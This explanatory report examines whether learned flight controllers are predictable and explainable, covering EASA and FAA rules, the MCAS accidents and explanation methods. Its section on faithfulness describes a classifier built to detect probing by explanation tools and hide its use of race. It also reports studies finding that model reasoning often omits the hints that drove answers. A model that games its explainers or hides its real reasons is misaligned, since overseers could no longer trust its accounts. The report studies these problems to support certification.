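# Predictability and explanation as requirements for learned flight automation

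## Learned flight automation and the people who must understand it

Learned flight automation is software that flies an aircraft, or helps people fly or direct one, and that engineers build by training it instead of writing out its rules. Its core is a learned controller, a function fitted to data or in simulation that turns inputs such as height and speed into commands. People can understand such a controller by learning to anticipate what it will do, which depends on how predictable its behaviour is, or by receiving an explanation of why it produced a particular command. The word transparency covers both predictability and explanation, but a system can have one without the other. A pilot may know exactly when an autopilot will level off without knowing the mathematics behind it. A crew may also be surprised by a system that displays a reason for every command.

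### From written rules to trained weights

An autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a target, such as a height, heading or rate of descent. Many times a second, it compares the measured value with the target and commands a correction that grows with the error. On most airliners, an autothrottle does the same for speed. Before departure, the crew enter a route into the flight management system, which combines it with stored data on navigation points and the aircraft's performance to compute a path, including where to begin the descent and what speed to fly at each stage. The system passes these figures to the autopilot as targets.

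Engineers write the rules for conventional flight automation. A pilot chooses among them by selecting modes, such as altitude hold, and an engineer can trace any command back to a line of a specification. A learned controller has no such lines. Most learned controllers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function and passes the output on. The whole network can be written as u = f(x; w), where x stands for the inputs, u for the output commands and w for the weights. Designers choose the form of f, and training sets w.

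A hypothetical network flies an airliner's descent and approach using four inputs: height above the runway, distance to the runway, airspeed and wind. It outputs a pitch command, a thrust command and a score for going around, which means abandoning the approach and climbing away. When the score passes a fixed threshold, the aircraft goes around without waiting for the pilot. A conventional autopilot keeps the aircraft lined up with the runway. With two hidden layers of 64 units, the network would have 4,675 adjustable numbers. Although this is tiny by the standards of modern machine learning, nobody could identify the number that represents "too fast" or "too high".

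Engineers could train this network by supervised learning, which needs examples that pair inputs with a correct output. Recordings of airline pilots' approaches could supply these examples, pairing the height, distance, speed and wind at each moment with the pitch and thrust that the pilot then commanded. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly measures how far the network's outputs are from the pilots' commands (for instance, by the average of |f(xᵢ; w) − uᵢ|² over all the examples) and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the gap. The trained network imitates pilots well in situations with many recorded examples. But pilots go around only a few times in every thousand approaches, so the recordings would have the least data around the most important decision, whether to go around.

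Reinforcement learning needs no examples of correct commands. The network flies a simulator, and a reward function written by the engineers scores each attempt. It adds points for touching down in the right place at the right speed, subtracts many for a hard landing, and subtracts a few for a go-around. Over many simulated approaches, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to favour commands that led to higher scores. Nobody specifies the height or speed at which to abandon an approach. That boundary depends on the balance between the penalties. If the penalty for a go-around is small, the network will abandon approaches that most captains would continue, and if it is large, the network will keep going. The engineers have to test the network to find where the boundary is.

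### How long the operator has

The operator is the pilot, remote pilot on the ground or air traffic controller who supervises or works with the automation in real time. Operators have much more time to think with some learned systems than with others.

A flight crew has minutes to evaluate advice from a planner that recommends where to divert. If a passenger falls ill over the ocean, the planner might rank four airports by weather, runway length, fuel and hospital access, and the crew can question the ranking, call the airline and choose differently. Air traffic controllers have between tens of seconds and a few minutes to evaluate proposals from conflict-resolution tools, which suggest a new heading or level for one of two aircraft on converging paths. Two jets approaching head-on at 450 knots each close 15 nautical miles every minute, so they are 30 nautical miles apart two minutes before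 they would meet. In that time, the controller must read the proposal, check it against other traffic, speak to a pilot and wait for the turn.

Systems that control the aircraft directly leave the pilot only seconds to intervene. On a normal three-degree approach at 140 knots, an airliner descends about 12 feet per second. From 200 feet, it reaches the runway in roughly 16 seconds, and a pilot who wants to overrule the approach network must notice the problem, decide and act within that time.

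### Three questions and four kinds of people

Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, studied Boeing 757 crews for NASA in the 1980s. In his 1989 report, he wrote that pilots on highly automated flight decks most commonly ask three questions: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? These crews used conventional automation, whose rules were all written by engineers, so the questions predate machine learning in the cockpit and do not depend on it. A good display can answer the first question, but the second calls for an explanation and the third is about predictability.

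Pilots and controllers need different information about what a learned system will do. Suppose the approach network is flying an aircraft at 600 feet in a shifting tailwind and the airspeed is creeping up. The pilot needs to know immediately whether the network will continue the approach or go around, because the crew must be ready to take over if it continues and to raise the flaps and landing gear if it goes around. The tower controller may have just cleared another aircraft for take-off from the same runway, and a go-around would bring the two close together. The controller cannot see the network's inputs or outputs, only the aircraft and whatever the pilot has time to report.

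The certifier, the official or engineer who judges whether the system may enter service, works months or years earlier and does not assess any particular flight. The certifier needs evidence that covers the whole operational design domain, the range of conditions for which the designers specify the network and show that it works. An accident investigator arrives afterwards, with plenty of time, one flight to explain and whatever data the recorders kept. Most of the investigator's job is to find out why the system behaved as it did.

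Operators also need to know when to disregard automation. In 2010 an engine exploded on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people aboard, and cut hundreds of cables. The Communications of the ACM article *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* recounts that the crew then received a large number of automatic advisories, including a suggestion to transfer fuel from intact tanks into damaged ones. They ignored it and landed safely. That automation was not learned, but it had bad sensor data, which a learned controller could receive just as easily.

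### What the European regulator proposes

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI in aviation by what is left for the person to do. EASA (2026) set out this scale in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The table condenses the paper's wording and adds examples that are not EASA's.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision | Software that sorts recorded flight data |
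| 1 | Supports a person's information gathering, analysis or decisions | The diversion planner |
| 2 | Takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight | The approach network with a pilot watching |
| 3 | Runs automated operations with limited or no real-time human intervention | The same network with nobody placed to step in |

The same network can therefore be classified as Level 2 or Level 3, depending on who is watching and what that person can do. In the same paper, EASA warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asked applicants, among other questions, whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

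The rules that would go with these levels are still proposals. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and explainability is among the properties EASA wants shown. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and as of 10 September EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is meant to carry the general framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* said this was planned for 2026, and Ryan reported in September that it was still to come.

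EASA also issues concept papers, which are guidance and not law. Issue 2, from March 2024, covered machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. The agency released a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. An approach network trained by reinforcement learning would therefore fall under guidance that is a few months old and not yet final.

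Manufacturers do not have to wait for all this to finish. EASA has already applied its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for new designs that the existing rules do not fit. An industry standard for developing aeronautical systems with machine learning may matter more to engineers. In *ARP6983 / ED-324*, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as their target for publishing it. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target of June 2027.

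EASA examined a plan to leave one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests. It concluded in June 2025 that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. According to *Communications of the ACM*, one of EASA's reasons was that current automation cannot cope with a pilot who is incapacitated, fatigued or only just awake.

### The American position

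The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) main public statement is still Version I of its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It has no scale of levels. Its central distinction is between learned AI, which stays fixed in service, and learning AI, which keeps changing. The FAA expects to assess a fixed system as part of the aircraft's design and to assess it again with each update. It treats systems that learn in operation as a research topic.

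The FAA expects its existing regulations, which require that equipment perform its intended function and that designers deal with its failures, to be adequate for learned systems, but the methods that support those regulations are a problem. In ordinary engineering, a designer derives detailed requirements from general ones and can justify each step. Training a network prevents this because the detailed "requirement" is now the network itself, perhaps thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic that nobody can trace to a higher-level purpose. The FAA suggests heavy stress testing of the component, followed by more tests of the system and the aircraft. It would start with functions whose failure has minor effects and with small uncrewed aircraft, then move towards more critical uses as experience builds up.

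The FAA wrote that AI "cannot be a copilot", though it can perform autopilot functions. According to the agency, pilots need a solid understanding of how the automation operates and malfunctions, and should not mistake it for a human they can reason or negotiate with. This position does not rule out explanations, but it suggests that the FAA would be wary of a cockpit assistant that gives its reasons as a colleague would.

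More recent American documents add methods without changing that position. Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE Aerospace and its sister companies developed a way for the FAA to argue for the safety of machine-learning systems based on a few broad properties. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still finds uncertainty about how to certify machine learning for autonomous flight control and collision avoidance, though the project behind it ended in September 2024. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the two agencies agreed in June 2026 to speed up the integration of automated flight deck technologies.

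### What is flying in late 2026

The best candidate for a learned system already in airline cockpits is ACAS X, the successor to the collision-avoidance system TCAS. Both issue advisories to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and pilots are meant to respond within about five seconds. A4A, the trade association of the large US airlines, has told the Senate that carriers operate with TCAS II and newer ACAS X variants. Whether ACAS X counts as learned depends on the definition. The FAA describes its logic as risk models developed through machine learning, and Bianco argues in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* that the agency thereby approved AI in the cockpit years ago. The engineers of ACAS X wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, set penalties for collisions and needless alarms, and had a computer work out in advance the advisory with the lowest expected penalty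 for every situation. The resulting table resembles a learned controller because no person wrote it by hand, but it is not a neural network, and a pilot still flies the manoeuvre on most aircraft.

A much newer system in air traffic management is the FAA's SMART platform (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), which was active at all 22 of the agency's en-route control centres by November 2026, according to Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*. It plans traffic well ahead. In AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies*, the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, speaks of spotting congestion 45 days ahead and moving flights by a few minutes. Even so, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office in October to review it, as Johnsson (2026) reported in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*. They worried that it could interfere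 with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information".

Dassault Aviation has flight-tested two AI cockpit algorithms on its Rafale fighter, with a version of the aircraft due in the 2030s in mind, according to AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (2026). The finalists of a competition at EASA's September conference in Cologne included FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit aid from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Ryan quotes the company as saying that the pilot remains the decision-maker.

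Automatic landing does not require a trained network, so an aircraft's ability to land itself is not evidence that it uses one. Airliners were landing themselves under conventional control laws in the 1960s. Garmin's Autoland can land a light aircraft whose pilot is incapacitated, which is much of what the hypothetical approach network does. The FAA approved Autoland for another type, the Epic E1000 AX turboprop, on 30 September 2026, according to *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX Turboprop* (Comoglio, 2026).

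Learned controllers that fly the aircraft have advanced furthest in military research. In 2022 and 2023, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force flew machine-learning agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in simulated dogfights against a crewed fighter, with safety pilots on board who could take over. For civil aircraft, a network with authority over the descent and the go-around is still a research subject, as far as the public record shows. No airline crew has years of experience with one, and most of what researchers know about how operators would cope comes from simulators and other kinds of automation.

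## What predictability means and what airworthiness rules require

Predictability is how accurately a trained operator can say what a system will do next in a given situation. It depends on the system, the person's training and the situation, so it makes little sense to call software predictable without saying to whom and in what conditions. For example, an engineer who has worked on the approach network for a year may foresee a go-around that surprises the captain, and the captain may foresee one that surprises the tower controller.

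### A simple measure

The most direct measure of predictability is the share of test situations in which operators correctly forecast the system's next action, P = C/N, where C is the number of correct forecasts and N is the total. P means little without a look-ahead time (how far ahead the operator must forecast) and a tolerance (how far off a forecast can be and still count as correct).

For the approach network, researchers could freeze a simulator at 600 feet and ask whether the network will begin a go-around within the next 10 seconds. With a tolerance of two seconds, either answer counts as right if the go-around begins between 8 and 12 seconds after the freeze. Suppose 20 people in each group judge 50 frozen approaches. Forty are routine, and the network continues all of them. The other 10 are marginal, with high speed or a shifting wind, and the network promptly goes around in five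 of them. The percentages below are invented.

| Who forecasts | Routine | Marginal | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots after a standard briefing | 98% | 60% | 90.4% |
| Pilots after two days of practice on marginal approaches | 98% | 85% | 95.4% |
| Tower controllers, who see only the aircraft | 97% | 52% | 88.0% |
| Anyone who always answers "continue" | 100% | 50% | 90.0% |

The briefed pilots' 90.4% is barely above the 90% in the last row, which a person who knew nothing about the network could score by giving the same answer every time. On the marginal approaches, where a forecast would be useful, the briefed pilots do little better than a coin toss. Two days of practice raise accuracy on these approaches to 85% without any change to the software.

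The score depends as much on the mix of situations as on the people tested. If only one test approach in a hundred were marginal, which is closer to airline service, the briefed pilots' overall score would rise to 97.6% even though they had learned nothing more. A useful report of P would therefore give a separate score for the difficult situations, alongside the score for blind guessing.

The look-ahead time for a prediction should be at least as long as the operator needs to act. Two seconds ahead, almost everyone will predict correctly because the nose may already be rising, but they will have little time to respond. Thirty seconds ahead, the network's action may depend on gusts that have not arrived, and even its designers could not forecast it well.

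### Reliable, correct, deterministic, familiar

Predictability is distinct from reliability and correctness, although people often assume that either one implies it. An unreliable system, meaning one that fails often, can still be predictable. If an autopilot disconnects every time the aircraft meets moderate turbulence, the crew soon learn to have their hands ready. A correct action can also surprise the crew. For example, the approach network might rightly go around because of a wind change that they have not noticed.

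A deterministic network always gives the same output for the same input and internal state, but a pilot may still be unable to predict what it will do. For example, a difference of half a knot might make it switch from continuing an approach to going around, while the pilot's display shows only whole knots. A captain who has watched 500 approaches in calm weather may feel sure about the next one, in a gusting tailwind, and be wrong. That feeling is perceived predictability, which researchers have to measure separately from actual predictability. The tower controller depends more on legibility, which is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer a machine's goal from its motion so far.

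### The rule that already exists

Airworthiness rules for large aircraft have required predictability for years, under 14 CFR 25.1302 in the United States and CS 25.1302 in Europe. Under paragraph (c), the behaviour of installed equipment that matters to the crew's tasks must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the design must let the crew intervene in a way appropriate to the task. The American text (eCFR, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*) requires the applicant, the company seeking approval, to show that qualified crew members trained in the equipment can safely perform all the associated tasks, with each item of equipment considered alone and in combination with the others.

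Like the definition above, the rule ties predictability to trained people. It covers only equipment that the crew use from their normal seats on the flight deck, so it does not protect a tower controller or remote pilot who cannot anticipate what the approach network will do.

The requirement originated when the FAA asked an advisory committee to examine how the design and certification of flight decks contributed to pilots' mistakes. The committee's human-factors working group reported in June 2004. EASA adopted the resulting text first, and the FAA followed in May 2013 with a final rule, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), which took effect that July and aligned the American standard with the European one.

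Manufacturers raised no objection in principle. Boeing welcomed the rule and had no specific comments. Cessna called the criteria "highly subjective" and expected certification offices to disagree about them, and Garmin said that very few applicants had truly complied with the European version. The FAA replied that differences of opinion came from having no criteria and that methods would improve with experience. It did not change the wording. Cessna's criticism has merit, because neither the rule nor the FAA's reply gives a way to determine how predictable a system must be.

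### "And why"

On the same day, the FAA issued an advisory circular with the same title as the rule, AC 25.1302-1 (FAA, 2013). The circular is guidance, so applicants may propose other methods. Its fifth chapter defines the behaviour in question as the combined effect of a system's logic, controls and displays on what the crew perceive. The crew need to know the system's limits and how to use it, but not its computer code.

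In *MCAS Certification a Human Factors Failure*, Spangler (2019), editor of the aviation blog Jetwhine, quoted a phrase from that chapter that seems to require more. The FAA says that predictable and unambiguous behaviour enables a qualified crew to know what the system is doing "and why". The phrase appears twice in the circular, and EASA used it in its own guidance. Read by itself, it would make a duty to explain part of the predictability rule.

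The next sentence suggests a weaker reading, in which the crew needs to know why the system acts so that they can predict what it will do. There the FAA explains the requirement as having enough information about what the system will do in foreseeable circumstances to operate it safely. A later passage on displays for automated systems supports this reading. It calls for feedback that answers three questions almost identical to Earl Wiener's, except that "What is it trying to do?" replaces "why is it doing that?" A crew who see that the approach network is going around because the airspeed is too high would have such an answer, since they would know the goal and the condition that triggered it without knowing anything about the network's weights.

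So the rule requires some explanation, at the level of goals and conditions. On a conventional autopilot, the mode display supplies much of it, and the circular's guidance relies heavily on modes. It says designers should display the current mode at all times and make uncommanded changes obvious. A learned controller may have no modes to display. Its designers would need another way to show its goals, and the circular contains little guidance on how to do that.

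The circular also exempts "automatic systems" from paragraph (c). These run with little or no human interaction, such as digital engine controls and yaw dampers (devices that damp side-to-side oscillation). EASA's examples include fly-by-wire systems. The approach network would fall under the rule because a pilot has to supervise it. An applicant could argue that a learned controller inside the flight controls is exempt because it runs with little or no crew interaction. That argument would be weakest when the controller behaves incorrectly, because the crew would then have to respond.

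### The hard case of MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how unpredictable ordinary rule-based software can be. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that trims the aircraft in pitch. Erroneous activations contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total. The FAA (2022) later identified three safety issues: MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, it could command the stabiliser repeatedly after resetting, and it had too much authority over the trim.

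Engineers had written every line of this logic and could have forecast its commands from the inputs, but line pilots could not. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of the international panel that reviewed the certification, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, says that the description of MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual during certification. As a result, the FAA board that judged training needs was not fully aware of the function either. On the measure above, the software would have scored close to 100% with its engineers, while pilots who did not know it existed could have done little more than guess.

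Spangler compared MCAS with the circular's wording about knowing what a system is doing and why, and wondered how anyone could have justified approving it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, published two months earlier, had reported that Boeing did not identify MCAS as needing to comply with 25.1302 and that nobody assessed it for compliance. Human-factors specialists designed no test cases for it because nobody had flagged it for extra scrutiny. The rule applied only partially to the MAX because the aircraft was a new version of a 1967 design, although its certification documents listed no exception. The review does not say whether anyone relied on the exemption for automatic systems, but MCAS could plausibly have seemed to fit it.

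The accidents are therefore poor evidence that the rule's wording is too weak. They show that a predictability requirement does little if the applicant decides which functions it covers and leaves one out. If anyone had tested MCAS against paragraph (c), it probably would have failed, because pilots did not know about it.

Telling pilots about MCAS would not have been enough. Boeing had informed airlines that the system existed by the time of the second crash, so ignorance of it explains the first accident better than the second. Even if Boeing had fully described MCAS, it would still have depended on one sensor, and pilots would still have had to stop it in time. Its designers assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one to recognise the malfunction and three to react. In that time the stabiliser would move 1.08 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second, which the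 designers thought a pilot could overcome.

The panel found no studies supporting the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure. In FAA experiments, general aviation pilots took many seconds, sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event. The second half of paragraph (c), on intervention, therefore depends on an assumed response time that needs testing.

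American regulation has since tightened. AviTrader reported that in late 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems that move the flight controls without direct pilot input. For the redesigned MAX, the FAA (2021) listed compliance reports under 25.1302 among the key certification activities. When it approved the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant human factors work.

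In *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) reviewed the official reports on the MAX and reported that there was still no guidance on how to validate the assumptions about crew behaviour in safety assessments. The group recommended that industry create a method, and that the FAA extend its circular to deal better with changed designs and combinations of failures. It also noted that in November 2022 EASA had proposed an update to CS 25.1302 and its guidance.

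### Showing compliance for a learned controller

EASA leaves applicants to propose how they will show that behaviour is predictable and unambiguous. The FAA lists five general means: a statement of similarity to an approved system, a description of the design, calculation or analysis, evaluations run by the applicant, and formal tests on equipment that conforms to the final design. It expects more rigour as a design becomes more novel, complex and integrated with other systems. A learned controller with authority over the go-around would rank high on at least novelty and complexity.

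A statement of similarity would do little to help certify the approach network, because the network has no approved predecessor. Relying on one would be risky even for a retrained version of the same network, since training can shift the go-around boundary without changing the number of layers or units. The FAA's guidance on changed products adds to this risk. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the guidance focused on large structural changes and did not treat changes in software or in the crew's role as "substantial".

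A description of the design that listed the network's 4,675 weights would be useless to a pilot. A description of its behaviour might help, such as a chart of the speeds and heights at which it goes around in different winds. Engineers could produce this chart by running the network on a fine grid of inputs across its operational design domain, which would also show where a tiny change in the input flips the output. This analysis would only identify where the network's behaviour is likely to be hard to predict, so someone would still have to ask crews whether they can predict it.

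The best guide to such trials is *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew*, from the Certification Authorities for Large Transport Aircraft (CATA), a group of the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities. The four agree that applicants should put varied, properly trained crews into realistic scenarios without telling them in advance what will go wrong. Observers then compare what the crews do with what the designers expected, and look for hesitation and odd strategies as well as errors. Questionnaires alone are not acceptable, because crews may not be aware of all their mistakes. The minimum is three to five crews.

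An applicant could add the forecasting test to these trials, preferably in separate sessions, since freezing the simulator to ask questions would make the trials less realistic. Five crews would be far too few for rare situations. If the true chance of a correct forecast in some marginal case were only 55%, all five crews would get it right about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The applicant would also have to settle on the training first, because the result would hold only for pilots who received it. The score would have no official pass mark. In its advice on evaluating crew errors, the FAA considers it infeasible to set criteria even for how often errors may occur.

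Nobody appears to have published an accepted method for showing that a learned controller satisfies 25.1302. The regulators wrote the circular and its European counterpart for conventional automation, and EASA's recent AI proposals form a separate framework that makes explainability its own requirement. EASA's planned second AI proposal may connect the two, and would be the natural place to define what "predictable and unambiguous" requires of a trained network. For now, an applicant would have to propose a method and negotiate it with the authority for each project.

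## What explanation methods produce and what regulators ask of them

EASA's AI guidance treats explainability as a separate requirement, so the manufacturer of a learned controller has to decide what explanation the crew will see. The approach network outputs commands without reasons for them. Most explanations of such a network are therefore post-hoc, meaning that a separate method derives them afterwards from the network's inputs, outputs or weights.

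### What the operator would see

Feature attribution divides an output among the inputs. On a cockpit display it might appear as a row of bars, with a long one for airspeed and a shorter one for wind. A common way to compute the bars comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share a group's winnings among players who contribute unequally, and his formula also works when the players are inputs:

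φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out input i, and n is the total number of inputs. The term v(S) is the network's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and all the others have baseline values, such as the averages for a normal approach. The result is a weighted average of how much the output changes when input i is added to each group.

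Suppose that height and distance stay fixed and only airspeed and tailwind differ from the baseline. The go-around scores below are invented.

| Airspeed | Tailwind | Go-around score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.10 |
| Actual | Baseline | 0.30 |
| Baseline | Actual | 0.20 |
| Actual | Actual | 0.70 |

With two inputs, each change has a weight of one half. Airspeed receives ½ × [(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.70 − 0.20)] = 0.35, and tailwind receives ½ × [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.70 − 0.30)] = 0.25. They sum to 0.60, the score's rise above its baseline. If the threshold for going around is 0.75, the network continues the approach. The pilot can see that airspeed matters more than tailwind, but not how many more knots would trigger a go-around.

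The bars also depend on the baseline. At an airport where this tailwind is normal, an engineer might reasonably use it as the baseline value. The baseline score would then be 0.20, airspeed would receive 0.50 and tailwind would receive 0, even though the network and the flight had not changed.

A saliency map serves a similar purpose for a controller that uses a camera. It colours the parts of the image where a small change in the pixels would change the output most. A pilot would be reassured if the map highlighted the edges of the runway rather than a lorry parked beside it. The simplest version computes |∂u/∂xⱼ|, the sensitivity of the output u to each pixel xⱼ.

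A counterfactual describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, such as "the aircraft would go around if its airspeed were 4 knots higher". The method searches for the input x′ closest to the actual input x for which the network's output is a different decision. Engineers have to define "closest", for instance by deciding whether 4 knots of airspeed is a bigger change than 3 knots of tailwind. A different definition can produce a different counterfactual.

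A surrogate decision tree is a simple flow chart that engineers train to imitate the network. One branch might be "if the aircraft is below 500 feet and more than 10 knots too fast, go around." Pilots could study the tree on the ground. Its quality depends on how often it agrees with the network. As with pilots' forecasts, engineers need to score agreement on marginal approaches separately.

Reward decomposition applies to reinforcement learning, where many algorithms learn during training to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. If the reward has several parts, engineers can have the algorithm estimate the future reward from each part c separately, so that Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a). For the approach network, a display could then compare continuing with going around (these numbers are also invented).

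| Part of the reward | Continue | Go around | Advantage of going around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate touchdown | +8 | +7 | −1 |
| Hard landing | −5 | −1 | +4 |
| Penalty for going around | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Total | +2 | +3 | +1 |

A pilot could see from this display that the network favors a go-around because of the risk of a hard landing. Engineers would have to plan for the display before training, because the approach network as described outputs only a score.

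A language model can explain a decision in ordinary sentences, the easiest format to read, such as "Going around because airspeed is 12 knots high and the tailwind is increasing." The text may reflect how the model reached the decision if the model made it. When a language model receives only another network's inputs and output, its explanation is a guess at the reason, even if it reads fluently.

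### One command or the whole controller

A surrogate tree is a global explanation because it describes the controller's behaviour across many situations. Attributions, saliency maps, counterfactuals and reward decompositions are usually local, meaning they explain a single output. EASA's guidance for engineers similarly distinguishes the trained model from its individual outputs. For methods, it refers engineers to *CoDANN II*, a 2021 report by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of neural networks for aircraft. EASA calls the report's methods illustrative because they mainly suit networks that process images. They would be of limited use for an approach network with four numerical inputs.

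Whether an explanation is global or local affects when a pilot can receive it. Pilots can learn a global explanation in a classroom, long before the flight. A local explanation depends on a particular set of inputs, so it normally arrives during the action or afterwards. To give one before the action, the system would have to forecast its inputs and explain what it would do with them.

Good global explanations become harder to produce as controllers grow. In a small problem, a reinforcement-learning system can store its values in a table with an entry for every situation, and anyone can look up what it will do. Problems with many or continuous quantities need approximations, usually neural networks. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024) argue in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* that the methods that scale best are less explainable and less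 predictable. They distinguish explainability, which builds trust and helps to verify the system, from predictability, which guarantees that the system stays within its certified limits. This is a looser meaning of predictability than an operator's ability to forecast the next action.

### Whether the explanation is true

An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the controller's output. A clear explanation can still be wrong, and operators cannot judge its faithfulness by how convincing it looks. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a lesson from DARPA's programme on explainable AI that users prefer decisions with explanations to decisions alone, but users could have that preference even if the explanations were false.

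One common test of an explanation checks whether changing the inputs it ranks highest moves the output more than changing other inputs does. But the changed inputs may form an impossible combination. An aircraft on approach at its usual height and distance cannot have an airspeed of zero, and the network never trained on anything like that. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness in two popular attribution methods. They built a classifier that used race to make decisions about real people but switched to an irrelevant feature when it detected the artificial inputs that the methods generate. The explanations then pointed to the irrelevant feature.

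Another test, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Julius Adebayo and colleagues, 2018), replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, which destroys whatever the network has learned. A faithful saliency map should then change completely. Some methods passed, but others produced much the same map as before because they were largely tracing edges in the image. A certifier could run this test on a camera-based landing system. A map that failed would be worse than no map, since it would look reassuring whatever the network was doing.

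Researchers can test a language model's explanation by adding something to the prompt that changes its answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. In the cases where the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer, on average, than the reasoning that mentioned it.

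In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a smaller problem when they tested models without planted hints. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models gave the same answer to both questions and argued coherently for it each time. The rate of such rationalisation ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Also in 2025, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that written reasoning almost always revealed a hint if the hint was too complicated to use without written working.

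All of these models are old, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. METR's result will probably stay relevant to aviation the longest, because it suggests that written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. The approach network computes a command in a fraction of a second and writes nothing. A language model attached to it would be explaining a decision it did not make, so METR's result would not be a reason to trust the explanation.

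Air traffic control offers a more promising arrangement, in which the system makes an explicit plan. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) concerns a digital twin (a detailed simulation) of the UK's en-route airspace, in which AI agents direct the traffic. It aims to assure, among other properties, that the agents can explain their plans with sufficient accuracy and fidelity. It proposes displaying each plan like the flight strips that controllers use to track aircraft, and having people assess it as they would a trainee's planning.

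Expert assessors can judge whether a plan is sensible, but their approval would not show that the agent is following it. The same framework calls for logs of radar data and clearances. Comparing the displayed plans with the clearances the agents later issued would be a stricter test and would also measure how well the plans predict the agents' behaviour.

### Two controllers with the same explanation

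Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help a pilot anticipate what the automation will do next. For example, two hypothetical controllers, A and B, use height, airspeed V and tailwind W. Above 300 feet, both command a descent rate of 5.3 × (V + W) feet per minute, with V and W in knots, which keeps the aircraft on a three-degree path. At 300 feet, A goes around if the airspeed is above 145 knots, while B lands at any airspeed. Trained networks could behave in either way, but written rules are easier to compare.

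The aircraft is at 600 feet with an airspeed of 152 knots and a tailwind of 8 knots, so controllers A and B both command 848 feet per minute. At the baseline height of 1,000 feet, with an airspeed of 140 knots and no wind, they would command 742. The Shapley formula divides the difference of 106 feet per minute in the same way for both controllers, attributing 64 to airspeed, 42 to tailwind and none to height.

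About 21 seconds later the aircraft reaches 300 feet. If the airspeed has not changed, A climbs away and B continues to the runway. A pilot who had studied the bars at 600 feet but did not know which controller was installed could only have guessed which would happen. More accurate bars would not have helped, because A and B behave differently only below 300 feet, which the aircraft had not yet reached. If the baseline included heights below 300 feet, the two sets of bars would differ, but a pilot could hardly tell from them that a go-around was coming.

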